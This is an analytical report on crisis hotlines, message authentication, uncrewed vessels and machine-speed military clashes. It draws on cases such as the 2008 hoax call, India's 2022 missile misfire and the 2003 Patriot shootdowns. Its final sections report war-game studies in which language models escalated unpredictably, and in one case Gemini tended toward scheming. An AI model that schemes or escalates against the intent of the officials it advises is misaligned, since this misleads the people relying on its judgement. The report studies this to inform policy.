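| Light | A camera that can see the lamp and separate its flashes | Software that decodes Morse, or the operator watching video | A lamp that the operator or software can flash |
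| Flag | A zoom camera pointed at the right mast | Image recognition software, or the operator | Usually by radio, since nobody aboard can hoist a flag |

The voice call is likely to work best if the satellite link is up. The link's short delay hardly matters with nine minutes available. The operator hears the call, gives the vessel's call sign and turns the vessel away. If the operator is supervising 20 vessels and takes two minutes to notice the call, seven minutes still remain.

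Without the link, the vessel's software has to interpret the call. A single letter signalled by lamp is easier to recognise than accented speech, but the lamp has to be in the camera's view.

The destroyer should also hoist two black balls with a black diamond between them, which the collision regulations require in daylight when a ship can't manoeuvre freely. Each ball is at least 0.6 metres across. At two nautical miles, with three minutes left, a ball that size is less than one pixel wide in a 4,000-pixel-wide image from a camera with a 60-degree view. If the camera zooms in to a three-degree view, the ball is about 12 pixels wide, which is probably enough to recognise it in clear weather.

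The vessel may avoid a collision even if it receives none of these signals. When two powered ships meet head-on, the regulations normally require both to turn to starboard, so that each passes on the other's left. A's software can make that turn without talking to B's crew, who can see it on radar. But the software might calculate its turn on the assumption that the destroyer would turn too, and would have to turn further when the destroyer didn't.

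#### Lookout and responsibility

The collision regulations require every vessel to keep a proper lookout by sight, hearing and all other suitable means. They apply to all vessels on the high seas, including warships, and do not specifically prohibit uncrewed ones, according to the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020). A could argue that cameras and microphones supply the sight and hearing, and that its operator or software keeps the lookout. That argument is weakest when the link has failed and the cameras can't read the destroyer's signals.

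Navies can make some exceptions for their own ships. The U.S. Navy's *Certifications and Exemptions Under the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea* (2008) recognised four uncrewed surface vehicles as Navy vessels that could not fully comply with certain provisions because of their construction and purpose. The regulations allow such exceptions for lights, shapes and sound equipment, but not for the requirement to keep a lookout.

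The regulations also do not excuse a ship's owner, master or crew from the consequences of neglecting ordinary precautions. If A's vessel hit the destroyer because its software missed the signals, A could not avoid blame because nobody was aboard. B might still struggle to establish who had been careless, since it could have been the operator, the commander who sent the vessel out or the engineers who tested its cameras.

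### The 2026 code for autonomous ships

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, adopted the first global safety code for ships that can operate remotely or autonomously. The voluntary code took effect on 1 July and covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026).

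IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* excludes warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships on non-commercial service. It would therefore not apply to A's patrol vessel, but A's navy could still adopt its requirements. Under the code, ships should comply with the collision regulations, and an operator should be able to override the navigation software immediately. Remote operators should be able to hear the radio calls a ship receives, speak through its radio and see whether the link is working. Only one master is responsible for a ship at any time, and that person may be ashore if nobody is on board. If A's navy followed this rule, B would at least know that one named officer was responsible for the vessel.

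In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Friedman (2026) sees a contradiction in a late draft of the code, which defines autonomy as operation without human intervention but also requires human oversight. The two can coexist if the software steers while a person watches, but that person has to notice a problem in time to take over.

A navy would also have to adapt the rules for a lost link. The code provides for a "fallback state", a preset condition that a ship enters when it can no longer operate within its limits. A cargo ship might stop or anchor in that state. If A's patrol vessel stopped near B's coast, B could tow it away, so A would do better to have it return home by a route that leads away from B, as with a drone.

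The IMO plans to adopt a mandatory code by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). Several delegations considered this timeline unrealistic and suggested 2036, according to the IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*. The committee's December 2026 session was due to work on a plan for collecting experience with the voluntary version.

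### Putting encounter rules into software

Navies have made more visible progress on programming collision rules than on programming CUES. The British defence ministry's ship certification body has produced a guide for developers that turns the collision regulations into functional requirements, according to BMT's *Maritime Autonomous Ship Systems*. The Pentagon said that American uncrewed surface vessels steered themselves and reported possible threats during Salaknib 2026, an exercise in the Philippines. Its account does not cover how the vessels would answer a foreign warship.

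In July 2026 the US Coast Guard said that several uncrewed vessels had been operating near major West Coast ports without prior coordination, according to MarineLink's *Coast Guard Issues Notice on Unmanned Vessels* (2026). The Coast Guard asked operators to notify the Captain of the Port, its officer responsible for the area, as early as possible. A navy could give a rival similar notice of its uncrewed vessels, including a radio channel and a telephone number for the remote operator.

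Parts of CUES would be fairly easy to program. Software can monitor channel 16 continuously, look up a signal group in a table and start a turn at the stated minute.

Safe distance is harder to specify because an engineer has to turn a captain's judgement into numbers. Suppose A programs its vessel to turn away whenever another ship comes within 1,000 metres. This would make collisions less likely, but B's crews would soon notice the pattern and could herd the vessel out of the strait. If A varied the distance to prevent this, B's captains would find the vessel harder to predict, making an accident more likely. A could instead program the vessel to slow down and call its operator when a ship repeatedly comes close, so that a person decides whether to give way.

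The software also needs rules about weapons. Many armed vessels carry a camera on the same mount as the gun, so following the destroyer with the camera would also aim the gun at it. B's crew could reasonably take this for a simulated attack, which CUES advises against. A could avoid this by giving the camera its own mount and locking the gun in a neutral position until an operator releases it. A should not program the vessel to fire whenever a fire control radar locks onto it. CUES only advises commanders not to point such radars at other ships, so a captain who did so to intimidate the vessel could start a machine-speed incident.

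## Proving that a crisis message is genuine

Officials who receive a message from a rival capital may have to hold back their forces because of it. Unlike a ship's captain, who can usually see the vessel that is signalling, they often have only the message to go on. Suppose State B receives a text in State A's name promising that A's drones in the strait will stay ten kilometres back from the line. B's officers need to find out five things before they rely on it.

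| Question | How a message can fail | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Did the claimed sender send it? | An impostor telephoned Pakistan's president in 2008 | Secret keys, digital signatures, calling back |
| Is the text unaltered? | Someone on the line changes "not" to "now" | Digital signatures, check numbers, reading the text back |
| Is it fresh? | Someone resends yesterday's promise | Message numbers, time stamps, keys that work only once |
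| Did a person with authority approve it? | In 1962 a real Soviet officer, Aleksandr Feklisov, discussed terms he probably had no instructions to offer | Limits on who may sign what, a call to a superior |
| Is it true? | In 1967 the White House told Moscow that aircraft were flying to the USS Liberty after the fleet had recalled them | The recipient's own sensors, independent witnesses |

Cryptography can provide good evidence of who sent a message, whether its wording was altered and when it was sent. It helps less in establishing whether the sender had the authority to send it, and it can't show that the message is true.

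### The hoax call to Pakistan's president

On 28 November 2008, while gunmen were still attacking Mumbai, a caller who said he was India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, reached Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari. The caller threatened military action unless Pakistan moved against the attackers. Cockburn (2008) reported that Zardari's staff had put the call through without the usual checks. Pakistan sent armed aircraft to patrol over the capital, and its air force was on "highest alert" for the next 24 hours, according to Reuters. The caller also tried to reach US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, but American officials ran their own checks and did not connect him.

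Pakistan's appeal to Western governments to restrain India helped expose the hoax. According to The Hindu, Rice telephoned the real Mukherjee in the middle of the night to ask why he had made the call, and he told her he had not. Mukherjee (2008), in *Statement by External Affairs Minister, Mr. Pranab Mukherjee*, said India first heard of the supposed threat from third countries and then denied it to them and to Pakistan. One call from Islamabad to Mukherjee's office could have settled the matter much sooner.

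The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax call claim* (2008) reported that Pakistan's information minister, Sherry Rehman, still maintained that the call had come from "a verified official phone number" of India's foreign ministry. The displayed number is weak evidence, because a caller can make a telephone display somebody else's number. Even a genuine ministry number would show only that someone had used a ministry telephone. Dawn, the Pakistani newspaper that broke the story, wrote that investigators had not ruled out a prank, a plot by someone inside the Indian ministry or a call from within Pakistan.

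Dawn also reported that some world leaders had thought an accidental war very likely. But Pakistan's aircraft only patrolled, which gave other governments time to ask questions.

Poland's former president Andrzej Duda fell for impostors at least twice. One posed as the French president on the night a missile hit Przewodów in 2022. Another, a Russian prankster, posed as the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026). Such calls can do harm even if the impostor makes no threat, since a president who believes he is talking to an ally may reveal what he plans to do.

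Zardari's caller did not need AI, which now lets far more people imitate a particular leader convincingly. Steins cites fake video calls to European officials, including one involving the mayor of Kyiv. King's College London's *New study analyses impact of emerging technology on nuclear safety* summarises a paper in which surveyed experts also worried that fakes inside classified data feeds might make leaders stop trusting their own intelligence services. Good fakes also make it easier to disown a real message, because a government that regrets a threat its minister made by telephone can say that somebody cloned the minister's voice.

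### What one-time keys can prove

The operators of the first Moscow–Washington hotline enciphered each message with a tape of random digits. An impostor without the right tape could have sent only gibberish. A replayed message would also have come out as gibberish, because the receiving machine would have moved on to a new stretch of tape. Operators destroyed the tapes after use, according to *The Washington-Moscow Hotline*. The later fax link probably worked on the same principle, with random data on floppy disks.

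The tapes gave much less protection against someone altering a message in transit. In the teleprinter alphabet, T is 00001 and W is 11001. If the tape reads 01101, the sending machine turns T into 01100. An intruder on the cable flips the first two digits and passes on 10100, which the receiving machine turns into 11001, or W. "We will not attack" becomes "we will now attack". The intruder can do this without the tape by correctly guessing where the word is in the message.

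A check number computed from secret numbers can close this gap. Suppose A and B have numbered a set of standard messages, so that 12 means "No launch detected" and 13 means "Launch detected". For their next message they share two secret random numbers, 37 and 58. A multiplies 12 by 37 and adds 58, which makes 502. A then divides by 101 and sends the remainder, 98, along with the 12. B does the same calculation and gets the same remainder. An intruder who wants to change the 12 to 13 must also supply the right new remainder, which is 34. Without the secret numbers, all 101 possible remainders look equally likely. If A and B replace 101 with a prime number 30 digits long, the intruder has almost no chance of guessing correctly. They need a fresh pair of secret numbers for each message.

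B also knows the secret numbers, so it could invent a message from A and compute a correct check number for it. B would know which messages it had invented, but a third state carrying messages between the two could not tell which government had written each one.

### A signed message and a failed replay

A digital signature solves that problem with two linked keys. A keeps a private key in its terminal and gives B the matching public key in advance, preferably by hand, because an impostor could supply a false one over the line. To sign a message, A's software reduces the whole text to a short digital fingerprint and uses the private key to turn the fingerprint into a signature. B's software uses the public key to check that the signature fits the text, and the check fails if an intruder has changed even one letter. Anyone with the public key can run this check, but only someone with the private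 key can produce a signature that passes.

Suppose A signs and sends this on 4 May: "Message 417. Sent 4 May, 09:14. Accept until 09:19. Our drones will stay ten kilometres back from the line until 18:00." An intruder records it. The next morning, A's drones are close to the line again, and the intruder resends the recording so that B will lower its guard.

| What B receives | Signature | Message number | Time | B's decision |
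|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original on 4 May | Valid | 417, new | Within five minutes | Accept |
| The recording on 5 May | Valid | 417, already used | A day late | Reject |
| The recording with the number and date changed | Invalid | 422, new | Within five minutes | Reject |

The signature alone would not have exposed the recording, because nobody had altered it. B caught it by checking the number and the time, which the intruder could not change without invalidating the signature.

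Time stamps depend on accurate clocks. If jamming has set B's clock ten minutes ahead, B will reject a genuine message as late. B can avoid this by sending A a random number and asking for it back in a signed reply. The reply must then be newer than B's request, whatever the clocks show. But B has to wait for a message to go each way, and the method fails if the line works in only one direction.

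### If someone breaks the mathematics

Digital signatures are safe only while nobody can work out a private key from the public one. On 2 December 2026, US cybersecurity officials announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not name the systems affected. The National Security Agency told operators of the most sensitive US government networks to speed up their move to methods that should resist quantum computers.

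*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects what outsiders have inferred or heard about the discovery. One cryptographic engineer inferred from the agency's guidance that it may be an attack on widely used 256-bit elliptic curves, which underlie common digital signatures. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him of a break in one such curve, P-256, but warned that cryptographers use "broken" in a special sense. A former agency official said people were reading too much into the advice.

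Governments seldom disclose which methods protect their hotlines, so it is unclear whether any crisis channel is at risk. Even a slow attack could be dangerous. If A uses the same key for three years, an intruder who needs six months to work out the private half can do so in peacetime and keep it for a crisis. A and B can reduce this risk by changing keys often. They can also sign every message with both an older and a newer method and accept it only if both signatures pass, so that an intruder would have to break both methods.

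One-time keys do not have this weakness because they rely on random numbers that the intruder has never seen, and no advance in mathematics will reveal those numbers. Banks and websites can't send keys by courier to all their customers, but two governments that exchange a few hundred short messages a year could. They would have to guard the couriers and both copies of the keys, and they could run out of keys in a long crisis.

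### Who used the key, and were they allowed to?

A valid signature shows that someone used A's private key, but that person might be a thief or a general who has seized the terminal in a coup. An intruder who controls the terminal's software could also show the duty officer one message and get a signature on another.

Steins proposes building fingerprint, eye, face or voice checks into the sending device. He rates eye scans as the most secure and the hardest to misuse, and voiceprints as the easiest to misuse. His rating of voiceprints seems right, since software can now copy voices. These checks would stop some thieves from using the device. But B would still be trusting a device that A controls to check A's officials, and a travelling president might not have the device nearby.

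Limiting what each key can do would probably be more practical. A could tell B in advance that its duty officer's key can sign acknowledgements and standard reports, that a promise to withdraw forces also needs the defence minister's signature, and that B should ignore any message that exceeds those limits. B could then judge whether a message was authorised without knowing who was on duty. The limits would also let junior officers send some messages without waiting for permission. At an Institute for Security and Technology workshop in February 2026, David Helvey, a former Pentagon official, said that hotlines depend heavily on such authority being granted in advance.

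A properly authorised message can still be wrong. False satellite navigation signals can cause an uncrewed vessel to miscalculate its position by several miles, and it would then report the wrong position under a valid signature. Most ships also broadcast their identity and position over the Automatic Identification System, whose messages are unsigned, so anyone with a suitable transmitter can make one of A's vessels appear to be on B's side of the boundary. B should compare position reports with its own radar, especially before allowing software to act on them.

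### Call-backs, code words and familiar voices

People on a telephone need simpler checks. The best is probably to hang up and call a number they already have for the other side. Rice did much the same in 2008. Calling back defeats a faked caller number, and the person who answers can confirm the wording and say who approved it. The check fails if nobody answers or if the intruder controls the telephone exchange.

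Officers can also agree on a list of code words, exchange it in person and cross off each word after use. Someone who has listened to earlier calls then gains nothing by repeating what he heard. But a code word doesn't protect the rest of the call, because an intruder can cut in after the caller gives it and say whatever he likes.

American and Russian officers on the Syria deconfliction line came to know each other's voices. Someone could now exploit that familiarity by imitating a voice with AI, so an officer who recognises the caller's voice should still ask for the day's code word or call back.

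The recipient can also ask for the same message by a second route, such as an embassy or a third country. This adds much assurance only if the routes are separate. Two messaging apps on one hacked phone count as a single route, as do two satellite circuits that pass through the same ground station.

### Jamming, cut cables and lost satellites

An attacker who can't forge a message may be able to stop it from arriving. In *Lost Signals*, Murphy (2026) asks whether leaders can still trust the hotlines built after 1962 in a crisis, and offers political and technical recommendations.

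The builders of the Moscow–Washington link planned mainly for accidents and bad weather. The Soviet Union built an extra satellite ground station near Lviv because winter storms threatened its others. The American ground station at Fort Detrick in Maryland has a target of more than 99.97 percent availability, which allows less than two hours and 40 minutes of failure a year. That is excellent in peacetime, but an enemy could choose when an outage happens.

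Some attacks could disable several routes at once. Steins warns about electromagnetic pulses, bursts of energy that can damage electronics over a wide area. Nuclear explosions can produce them, and several states now have non-nuclear weapons that also do. He recommends a network with shielded circuits, satellite links and ground stations that can work without GPS or the internet. Anti-satellite weapons and attacks on computer networks could also cut off leaders who are still willing to talk.

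The Institute for Security and Technology tested how people cope with such failures at its February workshop in Geneva. Diplomats, policy experts and technologists played the leaders of four fictional nuclear-armed countries. Damaged undersea cables knocked out the internet and secure military communications, and more systems failed as the game went on. The players were less and less able to tell deception from a technical fault, which made it hard to decide between diplomacy and force. Some tried social media and public speeches, but other players had no good way to verify those either. Messages through diplomats and third parties were easier to trust but could take too long.

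The exercise was small and used invented countries, so it can't show how likely real leaders are to make the same mistakes. It does suggest that two states should agree beforehand what to do if the line goes dead. The hourly tests on the Moscow–Washington hotline would reveal an outage within about an hour, but not its cause. A and B could agree that after a failed test, each will switch to a named backup route and send a standard message over it before drawing any conclusion.

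An attacker might also want to leave the hotline alone, because a government that hopes to keep a war short needs someone on the other side to talk to. But the hotline may share cables and satellites with the networks the enemy uses to command its forces, so the side that loses its links may be unable to tell whether the attacker cut the hotline on purpose or while aiming at something else. Bracken (2020), in *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3*, argues that the United States should treat attacks meant to cause maximum disruption to communications as a distinct category.

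### When checks stop genuine messages

Every check takes time and will sometimes block a genuine message. Near Deir ez-Zor in 2016, coalition air strikes on Syrian troops continued for 27 minutes while Russian officers waited to speak to an American they knew.

Most rejected messages may be genuine, because genuine messages are far more common than forgeries. Suppose B receives 200 genuine urgent messages and two forgeries over several years. Its checks catch both forgeries but also reject 5 percent of the genuine messages because of expired keys, wrong clocks or typing errors. Ten of the 12 rejected messages are then genuine. B should therefore keep any message that fails a check, mark it as unconfirmed and ring A, rather than discard it or automatically treat the failure as an attack.

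Until B has confirmed a message, its response should depend on how much harm a forgery could do. If the message warns that one of A's drones has lost its control link, B can safely alert its radar crews and move a helicopter out of the way. If the message asks B to switch off its air defences for an hour, B should insist on full proof first. If the message is a threat, B should also call A back before B's forces do anything that A could mistake for preparations to attack.

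Software can check a signature in about a thousandth of a second, so the check need not slow down even an automated system. B could let its drones act at once on a few signed standard messages, such as a request to keep a greater distance for ten minutes. An intruder who stole A's key could then push B's drones back for ten minutes at a time, but could not make them fire.

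## How long crisis messages take, compared with weapons

Software can check the signature on a crisis message almost instantly, but the officials who read it may need an hour to decide what to do. Whether they respond in time depends on how long all the steps take together and on how fast the fighting moves.

### Adding up the steps

If each step has to wait for the one before it, the end-to-end time is simply their sum. Call this sum T, and the average time between engagements g. The number of engagements that pass before a message can matter is then:

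N = T / g

Suppose drones from States A and B start shooting at each other over a disputed strait, and A sends B an explanation. The times below are invented and assume an unusually quick exchange of messages.

| Step | Minutes | What would shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| A detects the clash | 1 | Sensors and automatic alerts |
| A's staff establish what happened | 5 | Better logs, though people have to decide which to believe |
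| An official approves a message | 10 | Permission given in advance |
| A connects to B | 1 | Equipment, and a duty officer at each end |
| B translates and authenticates the message | 2 | Set phrases and software |
| B's leaders decide what to do | 10 | Plans made in advance |
| B's orders reach its forces | 1 | Data links |

The total is 30 minutes. With one engagement every ten seconds, 180 engagements take place before B's forces change what they are doing. Equipment that made detection, connection, translation and the delivery of orders instantaneous would save only five minutes, which leaves 150 engagements. If A instead let its duty officer send a basic message without asking, and this cut the approval step to one minute, A would save nine minutes without buying anything. Both changes together would bring the total down to 16 minutes, or 96 engagements.

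AI could also speed up the human steps, for example by searching a drone's logs and drafting a message within seconds. An official would still have to decide whether to trust the result and whether to admit a mistake to a rival.

### Delays in real cases

| Case | Delay | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Khrushchev's letter, 1962 | About 11½ hours | From the US embassy in Moscow to the White House |
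| Kosygin's hotline messages, 1967 | 8 to 43 minutes | From dispatch in Moscow to the president |
| The USS Liberty, 1967 | Almost 3½ hours | From the start of the attack to the arrival of the American explanation in Moscow |
| EP-3 collision, 2001 | 12 hours | From the US ambassador's call to the Chinese foreign ministry's answer |
| Strikes near Deir ez-Zor, 2016 | 27 minutes | From the first Russian call to the end of the strikes |
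| Loss of the Il-20, 2018 | 24 minutes | From Israel's warning to the missile's impact, by Russia's timeline, with no known message to the Syrian battery |
| Swiss relay of Iran's message, 2020 | 5 minutes | The Swiss part of the journey only |
| Indian missile in Pakistan, 2022 | 2 days | From the launch to India's first public explanation |
| India–Pakistan ceasefire, 2025 | Almost 3 hours | From the request for a call to the call itself |

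An average of these figures would be meaningless because they measure different intervals. Most end when a message arrives or somebody answers, before any forces have changed course. The 2016 figure comes closest to an end-to-end time because it ends when the bombing stopped, but it starts with the first Russian call, after the strikes had begun.

### How quickly weapons act

Engagement time runs from when a weapon system detects a target to the shot or impact. Published figures often cover only part of that, such as the time a crew had to decide. The values in three of the rows below are calculated from assumed speeds and distances.

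| Weapon or case | Time | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Close-in gun on a warship | About 7 seconds | Calculated: a missile at 300 metres per second crosses the last 2 kilometres |
| Iranian air defence crew, 2020 | 10 seconds | The operator's time to decide, according to an Iranian commander |
| Armed drones over the strait | 30 seconds | Calculated: two drones close from 5 kilometres to 2 |
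| American Patriot battery, 2003 | About 1 minute | The crew's time to decide |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | 7 minutes 8 seconds | From detection of the airliner to impact |
| Indian cruise missile, 2022 | 6 minutes 46 seconds | From detection by Pakistani radar to the crash |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | About half an hour | Flight time |
| Slow attack drone | 100 minutes | Calculated: 300 kilometres at 50 metres per second |

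Automated cyber defence can be faster than any of these, because a program can cut off a suspicious connection in a fraction of a second. Hawley (2017) writes in *Patriot Wars* that defence against short-range ballistic missiles is also too quick and complicated for people to control each step. Hawley is an engineering psychologist who worked on the American Patriot air defence system over more than 35 years.

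Slow attack drones are the exception, because a message could reach the other side well before they arrived. But the side that launched them might have no link to call them back.

During the 27-minute delay near Deir ez-Zor, coalition aircraft carried out 15 strikes, an average of one every 108 seconds. If automated weapons had attacked once every ten seconds, there would have been 162 attacks in the same delay. This is only an illustration, since the aircraft did not strike at even intervals and no air force could keep up the faster rate for long.

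A and B could not keep up that pace either. If each has 40 drones over the strait and every engagement destroys one, all 80 are gone in a little over 13 minutes. A message that takes 27 minutes would reach B after the fight had ended, while both governments were deciding whether to send more drones or attack something else.

### India's accidental missile launch

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile, into Pakistan. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022) reconstructs the flight from official statements and other public evidence. Pakistani radar picked up the missile at 18:43:43 local time, 104 kilometres inside India. It crossed the border three minutes later and crashed near the town of Mian Channu at 18:50:29.

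Indian officials said the missile had taken off near Ambala, about 175 kilometres from where Pakistani radar first detected it. At its reported speed of two and a half to three times the speed of sound, it would have covered that distance in three or four minutes, so India had about ten minutes in all to warn Pakistan. A warning was India's only option, because the missile apparently had no self-destruct mechanism.

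How well Pakistan tracked the missile is uncertain. Pakistani officials said it flew 124 kilometres inside their airspace in 3 minutes and 46 seconds, an average of less than twice the speed of sound. Unless the missile slowed sharply, at least one of their figures is wrong. Indian officials also disputed Pakistan's map of the route. At a tenser time, such errors could have led Pakistan to misjudge where the missile was going.

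India did not use the hotline between the two armies, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg News' *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022). Air force officials concentrated on shutting down the missile systems to prevent another launch. That was sensible, but somebody else could have called Pakistan while they did so. Pakistan's military, having heard nothing from India, announced the incident on 10 March. The next day, India's defence ministry called it "deeply regrettable" and blamed a technical malfunction, according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022).

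Indian sources later claimed that India had privately told Pakistan before the 10 March announcement. CASS, a Pakistani research institute, replied that no official Indian statement mentioned such a message, and asked India to publish when it was sent and which office sent it.

Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because an initial assessment suggested something was amiss, Bloomberg's sources said. The evidence looked odd for an attack. Pakistani officials called the missile unarmed, and it came alone. It hit no military target and killed nobody, and relations were fairly calm at the time, according to the Arms Control Association's *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*. People weighed this evidence without help from India. An automated system programmed to answer every Indian missile with one of its own could have fired before the BrahMos landed.

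Pakistan's air force stopped all military and civilian flights for nearly six hours after the crash. It reportedly kept frontline bases and strike aircraft on high alert until 1 p.m. on 14 March, about three days after India's explanation. If that explanation ended the alert, nearly five days passed between the crash and the end of the alert.

India also soon changed its account of the cause from a technical malfunction to human error, and in August the air force dismissed three officers for departing from procedures, according to DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022). Editorji's *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan* (2024) reported that the air force told a Delhi court in March 2024 that the missile's combat connectors had still been attached to a junction box. A government lawyer had told the same court a year earlier that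 the misfire could have led to war, according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*.

No official could have explained the connectors to Pakistan within ten minutes. But the officers at the base probably knew almost immediately that nobody had ordered an attack. A duty officer allowed to tell Pakistan this, and to give the missile's launch point and planned route, could have called while the missile was still in the air.

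### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the night of 22–23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The soldiers sent a friend-or-foe query, received no answer and fired in self-defence.

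The crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. American investigators found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

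Several safeguards that should have identified the aircraft failed together. The Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the cockpit did not show. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Tornado and the battery could not sort out a mistake in a minute even though they belonged to the same coalition, and two rival armed forces would start with less shared equipment and far less trust.

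In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any shot, so they left the system in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby.

That precaution failed about a week later. Radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor switched on its seeker, found an American F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

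In the days between the two shootdowns, a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16, SpaceNews reported. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, describes an American aircraft that mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and attacked it. This was apparently the same encounter, and if so, the pilot attacked because the battery had mistakenly locked on to the aircraft.

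The board called the Patriot's operating procedure "largely automatic", a design suited to heavy missile attacks. In 30 days, the batteries engaged nine Iraqi missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If software mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of the alarms would be false. Over a disputed strait in peacetime, where real attacks are much rarer, nearly all the alarms would be false.

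The board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley agrees that automation needs better oversight but doubts that people are good at providing it. He quotes an American general's description of the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". If a poorly trained crew approves whatever the computer suggests, the system is fully automatic in practice.

Adding a more senior decision-maker can also make a response too slow. After the second shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to obtain it, so the rule effectively took the Patriots out of the war. Iraq happened not to fire any more missiles that the Patriots needed to stop.

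### War games with autonomous weapons

No two states have fought a machine-speed war with autonomous weapons on both sides, so researchers have used games to explore one. In 2020 RAND, an American research institute, published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, which includes a war game set in a future where China dominates its region. The United States, Japan and South Korea try to counterbalance China, and all sides have AI and autonomous systems.

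The speed of those systems led to escalation the players had not intended. Before the game, the researchers had wondered whether anybody would care much if robots destroyed each other. But the first human deaths in the game "really raised the temperature", the game's lead author, Yuna Wong, recalled in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020).

Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to signal resolve. In a real crisis, that signal would leave less time for messages. For example, if B let its drones fire without approval, A would have less time to explain the next accident. The study was exploratory, and a single game can show how escalation might happen but not how likely it is.

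Iran reportedly tried to shoot down an American Predator drone in 2012, and the United States responded with diplomatic protests and fighter escorts. Lin-Greenberg, a researcher who has run war games on the loss of drones, used this case in Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) to show that governments treat uncrewed aircraft differently from crewed ones. A clash between drones may therefore leave leaders more time than one that kills a pilot.

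*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger experiment on what people do after an autonomous weapon makes a mistake. The researchers divided 214 people with military, government, intelligence or academic backgrounds into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president during a simulated crisis near Taiwan, in which many small Chinese militia vessels faced an American carrier group. In the first move, the teams recommended rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers told some teams that the weapon was accurate and others that it was not, and also varied how well trained its crew was.

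At the start of the second move, the president had used the weapon regardless of the team's recommendation, and it had misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese militia. Some teams faced a China that wanted to escalate, others one that wanted to preserve the status quo. China's attitude changed what the teams did, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no statistically significant effect. The 48 teams may have been too few to detect a modest effect.

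This result suggests that information about the other side's intentions still matters after a machine has made the first mistake. The teams received that information in a briefing, whereas a real government would have to infer it from messages and troop movements. The game also had only two moves, and the teams' choices in the first did not affect the second, so it could not show a clash escalating from one move to the next.

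Lamparth and colleagues also had three OpenAI language models, now well out of date, simulate the teams. On about half of the 21 possible actions, the simulated teams chose much as the human teams did. But their discussions were implausibly harmonious, and describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

In a 2024 simulation by other researchers, summarised by HAI, an AI institute at Stanford University, five language models made military and diplomatic decisions for whole countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Fujimoto and Benz note that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and that violent or nuclear choices were rare. They also report that Xu and colleagues found similar dangers in 12 newer models in 2025, and that models with better reasoning were no safer.

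Newer games make it harder to generalise about AI. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put models through simulated nuclear crises and found that Anthropic's Claude managed escalation much as experienced people do, while OpenAI's GPT tended towards wishful thinking and Google's Gemini towards scheming. *When the world's at stake*, a War on the Rocks article about another 2026 game, suggests that the goals a game sets may explain escalation better than the model's character. The game's designers ran each of their three cases only a few times and say they can't tell which explanation is right.

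These models played national leaders, so their choices are poor evidence of how a drone's targeting software would behave. They are more relevant to the human steps in handling a crisis message. *AI Arms and Influence* expects AI to play a growing part in judging escalation and in crisis communication. If B's staff ask a model what A's message means, any tendency in the model towards optimism or suspicion could affect the staff's advice.

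### When a late message can still matter

When machines do the fighting, crisis channels are probably useless during the first exchange, but they could still help afterward, because leaders may take hours to decide whether to widen the conflict. Suppose B's leaders need three hours to decide whether to bomb the base that A's drones came from. A message that takes 30 minutes would arrive after the drone battle is over but two and a half hours before they decide.

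Governments have often taken days or weeks to retaliate. Iran retaliated five days after the United States killed Qassem Soleimani in 2020. India struck Pakistan two weeks after the April 2025 attack in Kashmir. Leaders in both cases were angry and under pressure to respond, but they had to choose targets, prepare forces and consider what the other side would do next.

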